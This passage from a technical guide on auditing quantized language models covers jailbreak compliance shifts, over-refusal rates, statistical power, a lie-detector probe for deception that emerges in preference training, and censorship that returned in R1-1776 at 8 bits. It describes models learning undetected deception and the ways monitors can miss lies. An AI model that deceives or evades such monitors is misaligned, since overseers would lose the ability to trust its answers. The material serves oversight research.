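The same 4-bit Llama showed no shift when it was given the opening of its reply, but its compliance on jailbreaks fell by 10 points. To test whether the opening or the prompts caused this difference, Kaya added a short generic opening to the jailbreaks, and Llama's shift shrank to a non-significant −1.3 points. Llama's shift therefore depends on the model beginning its own reply. Qwen's compliance did not increase on these prompts even with the opening, so its shift may need a more strongly compliant opening, different prompts, or both.

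Quantization can also change how often models refuse safe requests, in opposite directions for different models. Abbas and colleagues found that NF4 quantization raised this refusal rate by 22.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered it by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pooled over all eight models, the rate rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%.

Small audits miss moderate shifts. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a conservative formula for the smallest shift that a paired comparison can reliably detect. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, it is

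$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\text{churn}}{m}}$$

where *m* is the number of prompts. With Qwen's 4-bit churn of 18%, 562 prompts can reveal a shift of about 5 points, but 200 prompts can reveal only one of 8.4 points or more. An audit with 200 prompts would probably have missed Qwen's 6.2-point rise.

Small audits can also exaggerate the differences they find. On the first 200 jailbreaks, which Kaya used to develop the test, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10 points more often, which looked highly significant. On 400 new prompts, the increase was 3.8 points and not significant after correction. Small samples can even make two nearly identical models seem to differ. On 150 prompts, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B shifted by +4.7 points, while the bf16 model with the same rounding errors added shifted by +0.7. On all 562 prompts, the two were within 1.4 points of each other.

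## Can a finding from a quantized copy be reported for the full-precision model?

An auditor can report a quantized copy's result for the original model after comparing the two on a few hundred items. Without that comparison, the result applies only to the copy, because quantization can change some findings and not others. In two published comparisons of 70-billion-parameter models, a lie-detection experiment gave the same results with 4-bit and bf16 weights, but 8-bit rounding brought back censorship that a developer had trained out of a model.

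### A lie detector that worked as well at 4 bits

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tests a way to stop preference training from teaching a model to lie. Cheap labellers can fall for plausible lies and reliable ones are expensive, so the researchers trained a linear probe to recognise lies from the residual stream at the model's middle layer, and sent only the answers it flagged to the expensive labeller. Both labellers were simulated. The cheap one preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time, and the expensive one preferred a flagged lie 12% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the language model. They then measured undetected deception, the share of the trained model's answers that GPT-4o judged deceptive but the probe did not flag.

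In most runs, the researchers trained bf16 LoRA weights on a fixed 4-bit base. To check this set-up, they repeated the training with a bf16 base and fp32 LoRA weights. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the two set-ups gave levels of undetected deception that agreed within the error bars at every probe setting. The higher precision also didn't affect the probe's AUC or false-positive rate at either 8 or 70 billion parameters.

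In the main result, with the probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 14% in the 405-billion-parameter one. But the two smallest models ran in bf16 and the three largest in 4 bits, so precision changed along with size. The bf16 and 4-bit results agreed at 70 billion parameters, so precision is unlikely to explain the trend. The 405-billion-parameter model was not run in bf16, so its result relies on the checks in smaller models.

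Error bars can overlap even when there is a moderate difference. Each evaluation used 200 prompts. If 15% of answers are undetected lies, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points for a single run's estimate and about 3.6 for the difference between two runs. Averaging over training runs reduces these errors, but the paper reports no equivalence test. It also compares whole training runs, so it doesn't show whether a probe fitted on the 4-bit model would work unchanged on the bf16 model.

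The lies were also easy to detect, with an AUC above 0.98 in every model. In a separate test on lies the models told without being instructed to deceive, the probe ranked the lie above the truthful answer only 53% to 72% of the time. A signal that weak might be more sensitive to rounding.

### Censorship that came back at 8 bits

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, refuses many questions about Chinese politics. Perplexity, an AI search company, trained a version called R1-1776 to answer them and released a 70-billion-parameter version based on Llama. The model card for *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* gives a censorship score of 80.53 for DeepSeek's model of the same size and 0.2 for Perplexity's. The released weights are in bf16.

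Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched the 70-billion-parameter model for topics it still refused in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They started the model's reasoning with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let it continue the list. For each topic it named, they had the model write six requests and answer them. They counted a topic as refused if the model declined to write or answer the requests at least half the time. They then started another search from each refused topic.

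The 8-bit model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including human rights and Taiwan, none of which the bf16 model refused. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and declined to answer, while the bf16 model described the protests and the crackdown.

An auditor who tested only the 8-bit copy would have been wrong to report that the original model censored, because the original didn't show that censorship. But the finding was accurate for Perplexity's customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the unquantized model during development but served a quantized one, which censored much more. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

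The paper describes the copy only as int8, compares lists of topics instead of answers to individual prompts, and reports no repeat runs. Still, a change from none to ten is unlikely to be due to chance, especially as the company saw the same pattern. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that R1-1776 showed no censorship on 10,030 prompts sent through Perplexity's service. The two results are compatible if those prompts were sent after the fix or went to the full-size model.

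Most other 8-bit copies in the literature behave much like their originals on average. R1-1776 differs in that its developer had recently trained it to stop a particular behavior.

### Why might rounding undo training?

In a forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks guesses that Perplexity trained the model in bf16 and that what the model learned was too brittle to survive rounding errors. One reply offers a simpler explanation. If training changes each weight by much less than the quantization step, rounding returns the weights to their old values and restores the censorship.

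This is true of most individual weights but not of their average. Suppose the step is 0.1 and training adds 0.01 to every weight. A weight that moves from 0.32 to 0.33 rounds to 0.3 both before and after training, so its update disappears. But a weight that moves from 0.345 to 0.355 rounds to 0.3 before and 0.4 after, so its update becomes ten times as large. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, one in ten makes such a jump, and the average change is still 0.01. For an update δ smaller than the step Δ, the change after rounding has

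$$\text{mean} = \delta, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\delta(\Delta-\delta)}$$

In this example the standard deviation is 0.03, three times the size of the update, so rounding makes the update noisy but doesn't remove it. A behaviour that depends on thousands of weights moving in a consistent direction could survive this noise, while one that depends on a delicate balance could be lost. This fits Marks's guess better than the idea that rounding reverses the training.

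Nobody in the discussion had tested either explanation. Another comment proposes measuring how far training moved the weights, which would show whether the updates were smaller than the quantization step. Kaya's method of mirroring and shuffling the rounding errors could show whether any errors of that size restore the censorship or only the actual ones do.

One further reply mentions a paper in which quantization undid the effects of some unlearning methods, which train a model to lose specific knowledge, so R1-1776 may not be unique. Another notes that DeepSeek trained R1 in an 8-bit floating-point format and suggests that quantizing may partly restore its original behaviour. That suggestion concerns the full-size R1, whereas Rager and colleagues tested the version based on Llama.

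Marks advises researchers to consider using the same precision for fine-tuning and evaluation. This prevents a precision mismatch from causing a surprising result, but they still have to test any other precision that people will use.

### Studies that ran only one precision

Many papers do not compare the quantized model with the full-precision one. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes to tell correct answers from false ones in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All three ran in NF4, which let the whole experiment fit on a GPU with 8 GB of memory. The best linear probes had AUCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on four datasets.

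The title rightly limits the finding to quantized models. The paper also says that probing "remains effective" under 4-bit quantization, but it reports no full-precision run for comparison. A linear probe can probably separate correct answers from false ones in the full-precision models too, because probe AUC barely changed at 4 bits in the studies that compared precisions. The exact numbers are less certain, because each test set has about 80 answers, which gives an AUC of 0.91 a standard error of roughly 0.03 on a single split.

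The best layer is also uncertain. On the easiest dataset, the linear probe for Llama did best at layer 32 and a small neural network did best at layer 28, because many late layers had nearly perfect scores. A small change in precision could easily change which layer scores highest. An auditor could say that the middle and later layers of the NF4 copy contain the signal, but shouldn't tell a developer to monitor a particular layer of the original without checking that layer in the original.

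In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) avoided the problem by running all five models in fp16 on one 80 GB GPU. The largest has 33 billion parameters, so its weights take about 66 GB. Wiryadi's stated reason was to keep quantization from confounding comparisons between the models.

An auditor with limited memory may have to choose between a small model at 16 bits and a large one at 4 bits. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) doesn't address this choice because it didn't vary precision. Its language-model experiment ran four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, all in bf16, and "compute" in the title means the size of the auditor's probe, which ranged from about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

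Their results show how much models of similar size can differ. A probe that read only the text of an answer detected lies with an AUC of 0.78 for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral and 0.91 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. That gap is far larger than the usual change in probe AUC from 4-bit rounding. A 4-bit copy of a particular 70-billion-parameter model is therefore probably a better guide to that model than a different, smaller model at full precision. A general question, such as whether language models represent truthfulness at all, can be studied in a small model at 16 bits, which avoids quantization.

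### How to check a finding

The check doesn't require repeating the whole audit at full precision:

1. Write down the exact build and software. This includes the quantization method, group size and calibration text, any layers kept at higher precision, the precision of the activations and the key-value cache, the program's version, and the chat template. The format of saved activations matters too. Goyal and colleagues saved theirs in fp16 but had to make an exception for Gemma, whose values exceeded the range of that format.
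2. Choose a random subset of the items and run the original model on them in the same software. For probes and reward models, both versions should read identical text. For refusals, each version writes its own answers, the same judge labels both sets, and a person checks some labels from each.
3. Run two controls, a second bf16 run with a different batch size and an 8-bit copy. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies changed up to a tenth of labels without a detectable shift, so some churn at 4 bits is expected. After R1-1776, however, an 8-bit copy can't be used in place of the original.
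4. Count the flips in each direction, and report both churn and shift.
5. Before describing a result as preserved, test whether the difference is smaller than a limit chosen in advance.

The auditor with one 80 GB card can rent a second to run the original model. Goyal and colleagues needed two such cards to run each of their 70- and 72-billion-parameter models in bf16, and three for one set of longer tests.

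The alternative is offloading, which keeps the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and copies each layer to the GPU when the model needs it. If the computer can copy 25 GB per second, copying the 140 GB of weights takes about 6 seconds for each pass through the model. Reading 480 fixed texts in batches of 16 takes 30 passes, or about 3 minutes of copying. Generating answers is much slower because each new token needs another pass. At 128 tokens per answer, the same 480 prompts take about 6 hours, which is still practical for a one-off check.

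### How many prompts are enough?

Rearranging the formula from Zhuang, Li and Fan gives the number of prompts an auditor needs to detect a shift δ 80% of the time:

$$m \approx \frac{7.84 \times \text{churn}}{\delta^2}$$

With 15% churn and a shift of 5 percentage points, the number of prompts needed is 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 470. About 70 of them would flip, roughly 47 in one direction and 23 in the other. Only the difference between those two numbers changes the overall rate, so more churn makes the same shift harder to detect.

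| Churn | Prompts to detect a 5-point shift | 3-point shift | 2-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 250 | 700 | 1,570 |
| 15% | 470 | 1,310 | 2,940 |
| 20% | 630 | 1,740 | 3,920 |

The auditor won't know the churn in advance. A pilot of 100 prompts gives a rough estimate, but if the true churn is 15%, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 8% to 22%, so planning for the upper end is safer. The subset also has to be random, because picking only close calls would make churn look much higher than it is across the whole test.

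### When is a result preserved?

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are the same, because a very small test would almost never find one. An equivalence test, like the one Bhandari and Wade used for steering, instead requires evidence that any difference is small. With a limit of 5 points, the auditor can call the rates equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the shift lies between −5 and +5.

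For paired yes-or-no results, the interval is approximately

$$\text{shift} \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\text{churn}-\text{shift}^2}{m}}$$

With 470 prompts and 15% churn, a measured shift of +1 point gives an interval from −1.9 to +3.9, which passes. A measured shift of +3 points gives an interval from +0.1 to +5.9, which fails. The +3 result also wouldn't be significant in an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, so the auditor couldn't conclude either that the rate changed or that it stayed the same. If the true shift is zero, the auditor needs about 510 prompts for an 80% chance of passing.

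Passing this test supports only a claim about the rate. An auditor who wants to quote particular answers as the full-precision model's behaviour has to run those prompts on that model.

### Which claims need the check most?

Some claims are more likely than others to change with precision, so they should come first when time on the full-precision model is limited.

| Claim | How rounding can change it | What to compare |
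|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned model has gained or lost a behaviour | The behaviour may depend on the precision used in training | Both precisions, before and after fine-tuning |
| The model refuses a given share of requests | Flips may not cancel, and the judge may treat the two versions differently | Labels on the same prompts, partly checked by people |
| A monitor works at a fixed threshold | All scores can move together while AUC stays the same | Missed cases and false alarms at the old threshold |
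| A reward model prefers one of two close answers | A small error can reverse the order | The sign of each margin |
| A weak SAE feature responds to a concept | Noise can hide the feature's activity | The feature's value on each token |

Fine-tuned models come first in the table because R1-1776 changed so much at only 8 bits. Moving from lower to higher precision can also cause problems, as in Yuan's experiment, when someone trains added weights on a 4-bit base and then uses them with the 16-bit model. Monitors need rechecking too, because QLoRA training weakened Duan's frozen probes far more than quantization alone did. It is safest to compare results against both the precision at which the developer trained and tested the behaviour and the precision users will get.

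An auditor can sort the quantized copy's results by margin and rerun those with the smallest margins at 16 bits, as Shewale and colleagues did with reward models. These reruns correct individual verdicts, but the auditor should keep them separate from the random subset used to measure churn and shift.

Claims about a strong direction need less checking, particularly at 8 bits. To show that quantization has moved a direction, an auditor should compare the cosine similarity between the original and quantized directions with the split-half cosine within the quantized model, as Varshney did.

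An auditor who can't run the full-precision model can still report the result accurately by naming the quantized copy, as in "The NF4 copy of this model, run in Transformers, refused 90% of the requests." Leaving out "the NF4 copy of" would turn this into a prediction about a model the auditor hasn't tested.
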